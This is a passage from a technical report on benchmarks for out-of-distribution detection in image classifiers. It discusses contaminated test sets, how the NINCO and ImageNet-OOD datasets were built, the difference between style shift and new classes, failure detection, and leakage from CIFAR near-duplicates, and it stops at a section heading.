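The formula overestimates the measured values by about 5 to 13 points, so these detectors accept contaminated images less often than ordinary known ones. On Species, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 198 of the 400 images, including 170 of the 228 that showed a known class, so $a$ is about 75%. The rate is probably lower for contaminated images because many of the known objects in them are small, partly hidden or in the background, whereas an ordinary ImageNet photograph usually shows its object clearly.

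The formula therefore describes an ideal detector better than it predicts a real one's score. The Mahalanobis detector scored 49.5% on Species, where lower is better, while a perfect detector would score 54%. If the Mahalanobis detector learned to reject every unknown image and to recognise known objects as reliably as it does in ordinary photographs, its score would get worse.

SSB-hard, a near-OOD set in OpenOOD v1.5, also contains images of known classes. The best detector on EVA02-L has an FPR@95 of 33.1% on this set, already below the 40% that an ideal detector would have, so some of the apparent room for improvement is not real.

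### What cleaning does to the scores

Subtracting the true rate from the measured one gives the amount by which cleaning lowers the score:

$$\text{measured FPR@95} - f = p\,(a - f)$$

Removing the contaminated images makes a detector look better if it accepted them more often than the truly unknown images, and worse if it accepted them less often. The effect is large only if $p$ is large.

Most detectors perform better on cleaned test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared results for EVA02-L on the full sets and the cleaned samples. The lowest FPR@95 achieved by any detector fell on all eleven sets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. The drop was 25.1 points on Species, 22.7 on SSB-easy and 16.1 on Places, but only 0.7 on the iNaturalist plants. These figures are less exact than the previous comparison, because some cleaned samples have only about 150 images and the best detector was chosen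 again after cleaning.

Cleaning OpenImage-O had the opposite effect. With MSP, the FPR@95 of the vision transformer in the table above rose from 35.2% to 36.1%. Judging from the counts, the model had accepted only about 8 of the 32 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues removed, so removing them raised the acceptance rate. The change is less than a percentage point because OpenImage-O has little contamination.

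Cleaning also changes the performance gap between detectors. On Places, contaminated images had hidden most of the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP, which was 1.2 points before cleaning and 7.9 points afterwards.

### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual checking could produce a test set that is both clean and difficult. An automatic filter would need to recognise known objects in difficult pictures, which is the ability being tested. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand.

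The candidate classes came from existing collections and websites. Of the final 64 classes, 35 come from Species, seven from a food dataset, and the rest from sources such as Places and Flickr. A class could not fall under any keyword of any ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan failed this test because ImageNet's orangutan class includes not only the scientific name of the Bornean species but also the plain word "orangutan", which covers both. By contrast, a northern elephant seal does not count as a sea lion, partly because it lacks external ears.

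They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Beside each image, they saw the five classes that a vision transformer rated most likely, as a reminder of the 1,000 options. They removed the image if any known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if it did not show the labelled subject, as in photographs of animal tracks. The reminders may have helped them find objects that a vision transformer recognises more than objects that only other networks recognise, which would slightly favour transformers.

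NINCO is clean but not easy, because its classes were chosen to be challenging. For a vision transformer with MSP, the mean FPR@95 is 51.9% on NINCO, compared with 39.7% on the cleaned samples of the older sets. With the Mahalanobis score, the same network accepts 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, mostly as burritos. A detector's results can therefore get worse when a team moves from a cleaned older set to NINCO, even though neither set is contaminated.

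A mean over these 64 classes does not estimate how often a detector will fail in use, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the things a camera might see. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class.

### Synthetic unit tests

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 artificial images that any good detector should reject. They include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and photographs with their pixels shuffled. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

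The next table compares four scores on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which processes an image with small sliding filters. The cosine score here compares an image's features with the average features of each class. All values are FPR@95.

| Network | Score | NINCO, mean | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | MSP | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
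| Vision transformer | ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | Cosine | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

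The black images differ only in size and file format, so a detector usually accepts all of them or none.

On ConvNeXt, ViM beats MSP on natural photographs but accepts every black image, which a camera with a covered lens could produce, as a known class. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant of it each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, while the cosine score did so on only seven. The scores that use features are often the best on NINCO, so an average over photographs can hide a complete failure on a trivial input. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore report the number of failed unit tests separately from the average.

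### Unknown images among the known ones

The known half of the test can be contaminated too. The 655 photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet's validation set, where they counted as known and make up 1.3% of the 50,000 images.

This share matters because the usual threshold allows a detector to reject only 5% of the known images, or 2,500 of the 50,000. If a detector correctly rejected all 655, they would make up about a quarter of those rejections. The detector would then need a more lenient threshold, which would accept more unknown images. The distortion is small at present, since even EVA02-L rejects only about a third of the 655, but it would grow as detectors improve. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid it by removing these images, and 980 ambiguous ones, from the known set.

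No practical combination of network and detector in the tests had an FPR@95 below 51% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Adding WordNet names to those GPT-5.4 had suggested for possible unknown classes lowered the best rate only from 51.3% to 51.2%. Expanding the comparison of ordinary classifiers from eight to 30 left their best rate at 64.4%.

These rates are much higher than those on the cleaned older sets, where EVA02-L averages 12.2%. But Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only pictures that people had already mistaken for a known class, so its error rate does not apply to unknown images in general. ImageNet's training images were collected through the same process and probably include similar mistakes. If 1.3% of them are also mislabeled in this way, the classifiers were trained to assign a known class to about 17,000 images that don't show one.

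### Is the border itself vague?

One objection to this kind of audit is that it assumes a sharp border between known and unknown classes, when none exists. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, a diesel locomotive counts as unknown because ImageNet's class is "electric locomotive", and so does a concert tuba, although ImageNet has "French horn". Someone else might reasonably call these unusual members of the known classes.

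Careful annotators disagree, which supports the objection. An earlier relabelling project had marked 474 ImageNet photographs as showing none of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked them with more evidence and found an object from one of those classes in 197 (42%). They could not settle on a label for 72 others. Of all 2,597 photographs they examined, 38% remained ambiguous.

Whether an image counts as unknown also depends on the classifier's purpose. "Orange" is a correct answer for the picture of the flying fox if the classifier should name anything it recognises, but if it should name the main subject, that answer is a mistake and the image should count as unknown. The audit uses the first definition, and its figures for incidental contamination depend on that choice. Its figures for categorical contamination do not, because "hay" is a correct answer for a picture of a hayfield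 under either definition.

But vagueness cannot explain the main results. The contaminated share of the Places sample would still be above 55% if every unclear image counted as unknown. Detectors also make many mistakes on images that are difficult but not vague. The best detector on NINCO almost always fails to flag Galápagos fur seals as unknown, yet a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a larger class list, labels 92% of the same photographs as fur seals and 6% as sea lions.

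Fi-ImageNet-1k allows a similar check, because its annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as close relatives of the original class. The other 297 are less subtle, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Rozumnyi and colleagues applied a form of MSP to eight networks that match pictures with text. The average FPR@95 was 83.1% for the close relatives and 75.6% for the rest, so close resemblance accounts for only a small part of the difficulty.

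The usual way to deal with ambiguous images is to leave them out, as NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k do. This makes the labels more reliable, but a system in use will still receive such images, and the test gives little information about how it handles them.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) proposes replacing the border between known and unknown classes with a scale. It compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, small changes can lead from a known class to an unknown one with no obvious point where the label should switch.

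The Incremental Shift OOD benchmark sorts test images by how far they differ from the known set in meaning and, separately, in appearance. An automatic method measures both differences, using language to help split the image features. A second set, made up of generated images, adds more variety in appearance. Most detectors improved considerably as the difference in meaning grew, as a new-class detector should. GradNorm and some others depended less on meaning, and some methods also tended to flag images of known classes whose appearance had changed greatly.

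A scale can show how different an image must be before a detector flags it, which a single FPR@95 cannot. But the measuring method replaces the annotators' judgement, so its errors become errors in the benchmark. A deployed system must also still accept or reject each image, so someone has to decide where on the scale rejection should begin.

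## Do detectors notice new classes or only a change of style?

Unknown test images show new classes, but they usually also come from another collection, with its own cameras, framing and subjects. A detector can score well by noticing only the change of collection, for example by telling MNIST digits from photographs. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD sets as differing from the known set only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also looking very different.

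Suppose the unknown set contains many scanned maps and diagrams. A detector that flags any image with printed text will catch them, but it will also flag a photograph of a bus with an advertisement on its side, even if "bus" is a known class. To find out what a detector responds to, a tester needs unknown images that look like the known ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a set, ImageNet-OOD, for ImageNet-1K.

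### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the style constant

ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, and its makers collected both in the same way. Taking the unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet-21K therefore keeps the change of style small, but many sets made this way contain known classes. Yang and colleagues removed doubtful classes in four steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, lies above the known class "ice cream" and includes pictures of it.
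2. They removed everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, although the tree does not place it above "cattle".
3. They removed classes that a broader reading of the known ones would cover. A network that knows only dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unusual member of a known class.
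4. They compared the remaining classes with the known ones by eye and left out pairs that people confuse, such as viola and violin.

The first two steps left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues so considered only pairs in which the candidate and the known class share a direct parent, as "oven" and "microwave" do, which left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another six reviewing images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors, with about 50 images per class.

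The set has no animal or plant classes, so it cannot test whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar animal. The shortcut in the comparisons assumes that classes far apart in the tree are easy to tell apart, but Yang and colleagues give a counterexample. Nearly all pictures of an "aqualung", a diver's breathing apparatus, show a scuba diver, which is a known class in a distant part of the tree. The final review should have caught most such images, but some may remain.

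### Most of the gains over MSP disappear

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Two of the scores are new to this report. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the weights of each class. ASH-B sets most feature values to zero and the rest to the same value before computing the logits. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks, for new-class detection on two unknown sets and for failure detection on one.

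| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

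On OpenImage-O, Max-Logit, ViM and ASH-B beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beats MSP by 0.7 points, ViM matches it and ASH-B trails it by 0.3. No score beats MSP by a full point on ImageNet-OOD, and the last three in the table trail it by at least 15. Some of that deficit may come from their settings, which Yang and colleagues took from the original papers and which may not suit all 13 networks.

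The smaller gains do not by themselves prove that the detectors had relied on style, because the two unknown sets also differ in their classes and ImageNet-OOD is harder for MSP too. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which each detector disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B pictures containing text. OpenImage-O supplied clearer examples of both. A dozen extreme images per dataset is weak evidence, and their experiments with known objects in unfamiliar styles test reliance on style more directly.

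### Known objects in an unfamiliar style

A detector of new classes should rate a drawing of a known object as more familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. To test this, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-Sketch as the known set and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown set. They also set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified images it flagged at that threshold.

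| Score | AUROC, sketches against new classes | Correct ordinary photographs flagged | Correct corrupted photographs flagged | Correct artistic renditions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.4% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 41.0% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 36.9% | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 31.8% | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.7% | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
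| Nearest neighbour | 26.3% | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Every AUROC is below chance. The nearest-neighbour score rates a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of pairs. If flagged images were discarded, ViM would remove 85.3% of the corrupted photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and MSP would remove 53.6%.

Drawings and paintings might simply be further from ImageNet than the photographs in ImageNet-OOD are. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained without ImageNet, to measure how far each image is from its closest ImageNet-1K image. They sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line to each dataset:

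$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

For the energy score, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ is 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals also don't overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they do for MSP. So at a similar distance, the newer scores detect a known object in a new style more easily than a new object in the usual style. This comparison is approximate because $\alpha$ describes the gap at distance zero, which is the same at other distances only if the two lines have equal slopes.

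For example, ResNet-50 correctly labeled a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, with almost 100% confidence, and all the scores tested ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. ResNet-50 still labeled it correctly, with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Its rank fell to 83.7% with the energy score, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct.

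### The check with untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so all images are equally unfamiliar to it. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a sound detector applied to such a network should score about 50% on any test images. They tested seven detectors on five untrained copies of ResNet-50, using ImageNet-1K as the known set.

The detectors flagged strongly blurred photographs as unknown, with AUROCs above 50%. On very noisy photographs and on ImageNet-R, the AUROCs were below 50%, so the detectors rated these images as more familiar than ordinary photographs. The AUROCs were near 50% only on ImageNet-OOD. Similar biases appeared with two other kinds of convolutional network, except for ViM on one of them.

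The networks could not recognise objects, so these results can only come from simple properties of the pixels. A detector can therefore separate two datasets without any information about their classes. The check also supports the design of ImageNet-OOD, because detectors that react to blur and noise showed no similar difference between its images and ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Untrained networks scored the renditions in ImageNet-R as more familiar than photographs, whereas detectors on trained networks tend to flag the renditions. Training evidently changes which styles a detector flags, so the result from untrained networks does not show that trained networks have the same biases.

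### The goal decides which score wins

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at new-class detection but trails it by 2.8 points at failure detection. The two tests use the same images, networks and scores, and differ only in how they treat misclassified images of known classes. If the classifier labels a husky as a malamute, a new-class detector should accept the image because both breeds are known, while a failure detector should flag it because the label is wrong.

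Yang and colleagues explained the reversal by splitting the images into three groups: known images with a correct label, known images with a wrong label, and unknown images. For each pair of groups, the table shows how often each score ranks an image from the first group above one from the second.

| Pair of groups | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct known above unknown | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Wrong known above unknown | 54.7% | 61.8% |
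| Correct known above wrong known | 86.4% | 77.7% |

For new-class detection, the overall AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,P(\text{correct} > \text{unknown}) + (1-a)\,P(\text{wrong} > \text{unknown})$$

With an accuracy of 77%, this gives 79.5% for MSP and 80.7% for Max-Logit, close to the published averages. Max-Logit loses about half a point on correctly classified images and gains 1.6 points on misclassified ones, so its whole advantage comes from accepting images from known classes that the classifier got wrong.

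In failure detection, these images make up about a quarter of those the detector should flag. Weighting the first and third rows by 75% and 25% gives 86.8% for MSP and 84.2% for Max-Logit, again close to the published figures.

Softmax may explain this. If the husky image gets a logit of 12 for both "husky" and "malamute" and much lower logits for every other class, its MSP is about 50% because the two breeds share the probability, but its Max-Logit is still 12. An unknown gadget with one logit of 7 and no other logit close to it may have a higher MSP than the husky but a lower Max-Logit.

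Which score is better depends on the tester's purpose. Yang and colleagues call Max-Logit's behaviour the opposite of what a system needs for catching failures. But it suits someone collecting examples of new classes, who would waste time on a misclassified husky because it belongs to a known class.

### Failure detection across many kinds of shift

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that most research on OOD detection has the stated goal of catching a classifier's mistakes but measures how well a score separates two datasets. For example, if a classifier labels apes and bears, a detector gains credit for accepting a misclassified ape from the known set, although it has let a mistake through. It may also gain credit for flagging a correctly labelled ape of an unfamiliar species, depending on whether the tester counts that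 species as out-of-distribution. The researchers accept the usual test for anomaly detection, where there is no classifier to make mistakes.

They tested scores from four research areas whose methods had seldom been compared with each other. The next table shows selective risk averaged over all thresholds for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better, and they are comparable only within a row because the mix of known and unknown images changes between rows.

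| Test images | MSP | Max-Logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar members of known groups | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes, house numbers from SVHN | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

For the second row, they grouped the 100 classes into broader ones and left one member of each group out of the training data. MSP is best in the first three rows, where every image has a correct label. The other two scores lead only on new classes, and by small margins. Across all their datasets, no method consistently beat MSP or its version with Monte Carlo dropout.

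Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding errors had put MSP at a disadvantage in many published comparisons. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 99.999999% from 100%. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the confidence values and erased their order. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 85.9% with 32 bits and 94.9% with 64 bits. Logits do not have this problem, so some of the reported gains of logit scores over MSP may have come from rounding errors.

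### Full-spectrum detection

Zhang and colleagues use the term "full-spectrum detection" for their ImageNet tests in which covariate-shifted images count as known. One reason for this rule is that a blurred dog is still a dog. They also argue that, in practice, a system that withholds its answer whenever a picture is blurred cannot benefit from a classifier that copes with blur.

For ImageNet-1K, the shifted images come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, and the unknown sets stay the same. The table compares AUROC on ResNet-50 in the standard and full-spectrum tests. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, and ASH is the family that includes ASH-B. The full-spectrum figures for ASH come from *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

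| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 95.7% | 86.8% |

ASH has the best near-OOD result of the four in the standard test and the worst in the full-spectrum test. MOS, which arranges the classes in two levels, had the smallest drop of all the methods, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on randomly distorted and mixed copies of the images (AugMix) raised SHE's near-OOD result from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best at the time.

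These averages hide how badly the detectors handle the shifted images. The known set has 45,000 ordinary photographs and about 50,000 shifted images, so the full-spectrum AUROC is roughly

$$0.47 \times \text{AUROC on ordinary images} + 0.53 \times \text{AUROC on shifted images}$$

MSP's results of 60.8% overall and 76.0% on ordinary images imply about 47% on shifted images, so MSP is slightly more likely to rank a near-OOD image above a shifted image of a known class than the reverse.

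However, the classifier also mislabels many of the shifted images. Its accuracy is 76.2% on the ordinary images and 54.4% on the ordinary and shifted images combined, which implies about 35% on the shifted ones. A failure detector should therefore flag nearly two thirds of the shifted images. The full-spectrum test counts each of these flags as a mistake, so a detector can score low because it correctly flags wrong predictions.

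Lu and colleagues improved on these results with CLIP. Their method, LSA, learns text descriptions for the known classes and for imagined unknown ones, then compares each image with both. It reached 78.2% on the near sets and 86.9% on the far sets for ImageNet-1K. But they added an extra score for the near sets only. On the ImageNet-200 benchmark, it raised the near result from 82.4% to 85.4% and would have lowered the far result from 91.0% to 88.5%. A deployed system would have to use one rule for both, since there is no way to tell in advance which kind of unknown image will come next.

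*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, of the related methods it compares, a form of ASH still does best on the full-spectrum tests.

Other recent papers, like that of Mucsányi and colleagues, do the opposite and reward detectors for flagging changes of style. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as unknown sets in one experiment. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tunes detectors on new classes, then also counts flagging covariate shifts as a success. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method meant to detect both new classes and covariate shifts.

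### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better datasets cannot solve the underlying problem. Their case against detectors built on ordinary classifiers runs as follows:

1. The task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For semantic shift, that means deciding whether it belongs to a new class.
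2. A classifier has no reason to learn features that do not help it separate the known classes.
3. Scores based on features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. An unknown input can have ordinary features, and a known one can have unusual features.
4. Scores based on logits measure doubt about which known label applies. A known input can be ambiguous, and an unknown one can strongly resemble a single class.
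5. A score can therefore measure exactly what it was designed to measure and still give the wrong answer about whether an input is OOD.

A small experiment supports the claim about learned features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% test accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals almost completely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

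To measure the problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both the known and the unknown images. Real detectors don't have examples of the unknown images in advance, but even with them, the classifier could not separate some ImageNet-OOD images from known ones. The error was still over 5% for the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but they measured it only for a linear classifier on the last layer's features. A more flexible classifier or features from an earlier layer might do better.

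A second error arises because most features don't help distinguish known from unknown images. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But choosing those directions required access to the unknown images, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Networks are rightly unsure which label to give ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes, and logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were as confident about the "striped" pictures in Textures as about known images. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% over 14 models and three unknown sets.

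Their example from text is weaker. A language model trained on another set of sentence pairs accepted 95.6% of the pairs in SNLI. But as with the restaurant reviews, accepting these pairs isn't necessarily a mistake, because both sets have the same task and labels.

Li and colleagues then consider several repairs:

- **Training on outlier images** helps with unknown images similar to the ones used. In their CIFAR-10 experiment it did not help with MNIST, and it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.
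- **Adding an "unknown" class** has the same limit. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but often missed hamsters and mice.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** shrinks as the training set grows, because the data leave less doubt about the right weights. With unlimited training data it would vanish, although unknown classes would still exist.
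- **Larger models** make fewer errors. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of MSP fell from 77.4% with ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest model, which is still more than half.

Modelling the probability of the inputs themselves looks more promising, because it does not depend on class labels. But the odds that an input is OOD also depend on how likely it is under the other distribution:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

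Li and colleagues illustrate this with known values from a normal distribution around 0 and unknown values from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be unknown, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 92.1%, so a model that describes the known data better can be worse at detecting unknown data.

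The argument shows that detectors of this kind are not guaranteed to work on a new kind of input, but not how often they will fail in a particular use, which depends on the unknown inputs. A poor benchmark result may also simply reflect a mistake in the test setup. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds a similar gap between real detectors and ones trained with unknown examples, but traces the failure on one benchmark to an unknown set that included a class from training. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

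### When any unfamiliar input is worth flagging

The mismatch matters less if a system is supposed to flag whatever looks unusual, because detecting unusual features is then close to what the user wants. In medical imaging, an ink mark on a picture does not change the diagnosis, but staff may want to check the picture before trusting the classifier. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses this broader aim for medical and industrial images, counting ink annotations and similar marks as OOD along with new classes. It defines OOD separately for each test because no fixed border exists.

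This reply is strongest when a human check takes little effort and a wrong prediction has serious consequences. It is weaker where unfamiliar inputs are common and the classifier handles them well, as with the intensive care patients from another hospital. The right response to an alarm also depends on what caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that even shifts of the same type can carry different risks and need different treatment. For example, software can clean up a noisy image, but an operator who gets the same alarm for every unfamiliar input can't tell from it that noise is the problem.

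Existing detectors also don't reliably notice everything unusual. In the experiments in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect*, detection performance changed with the colour of the ink mark, and it dropped more for methods based on features than for those based on confidence. A user who wants to catch every ink mark therefore has to test the detector on marks of different colours.

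## How do duplicates, tuning and pretraining distort the test?

Even a carefully chosen test set gives misleading results if information about it reaches the model or its tuning before the test. This problem, known as leakage, is common in research that uses machine learning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They sort the causes into three groups:

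- **No clean separation between training and test data.** For example, duplicates appear on both sides, or researchers use the test data to choose features.
- **Illegitimate features.** The model relies on information that it should not have in practice, such as a patient's blood pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.
- **A test set that does not match the claim.** The test cases differ from those the study draws conclusions about, or depend on the training cases, as with repeated records of one person.

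### Near-duplicates in the CIFAR test sets

The CIFAR photographs come from automatic web searches, which often return several versions of the same picture. Removing exact copies leaves behind versions with a different crop, colour or contrast. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for duplicates across the official training and test sets. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the closest training image for each test image. An annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. Duplicates included exact copies, edited versions of the same shot, and different pictures that look the same at first glance.

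CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, of which 286 and 891, respectively, had a duplicate in the training set. Another 39 and 104 duplicated other test images, bringing the totals to about 3.3% and 10%. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 of birds. The count depends on how duplicates are defined and searched for, and an earlier team had put the CIFAR-10 share at 8%.

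A 110-layer ResNet made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test images that have duplicates in the training set, and misclassified 2.9% of such images in CIFAR-100. Its error rates on the full test sets were 5.3% for CIFAR-10 and 26.1% for CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler then replaced all the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images, the source of both datasets, and left the training sets unchanged. The table shows the error rates on the original test sets and on the new ones, called ciFAIR.

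| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

Every network got worse, by an average of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. The only change in ranking was on CIFAR-10, where Wide ResNet and DenseNet, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places. But all six networks are large enough to memorise the whole training set, so the comparison does not show whether duplicates had put smaller networks at a disadvantage.

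Part of the increase must have come from the replacement images being harder than the images that stayed, perhaps because the selection rejected any candidate that closely resembled an existing image. Simply deleting the 891 CIFAR-100 images would have raised ResNet-110's error rate to about 28.3%, not 29.2%. On CIFAR-10, deletion alone would account for only about 0.15 of the 0.51-point increase.

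Fashion-MNIST has the same problem. *Training on test data* (2019) describes a version without near-duplicates, which leaves out 5.98% of the test images. The accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on this version.

### How duplicates raise confidence

Training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 100% on every training image, and usually on shifted and mirrored copies too. A test image that nearly duplicates a training image produces almost the same features, so the network is very confident about it. This confidence counts as a success in new-class detection, because the image belongs to a known class, and in failure detection, because the predicted label is nearly always right.

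Barz and Denzler measured only accuracy, but a short calculation limits the effect on detection. If a share $d$ of the known test images have duplicates in the training set, then

$$\text{AUROC} = d\,A_{\text{dup}} + (1-d)\,A_{\text{new}}$$

where $A_{\text{dup}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the AUROCs for the duplicated images and the rest. MSP scores 80.3% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. Even if all the duplicated images ranked above every unknown image, the AUROC for the rest would still be 78.4%. Duplicates therefore add at most 1.9 points, and less than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

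That is small, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the best method that doesn't use outlier images beats MSP by only 0.8 points on the same CIFAR-100 test. Duplicates help all methods, so they distort the comparison only if they help some methods more than others. They also affect FPR@95. If no duplicated image is among the lowest-scoring 5% of known images, the threshold rejects about 5.5% of the non-duplicated ones, so it is slightly stricter than it appears and lets fewer unknown images through.

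### Tuning on the dataset used for the test

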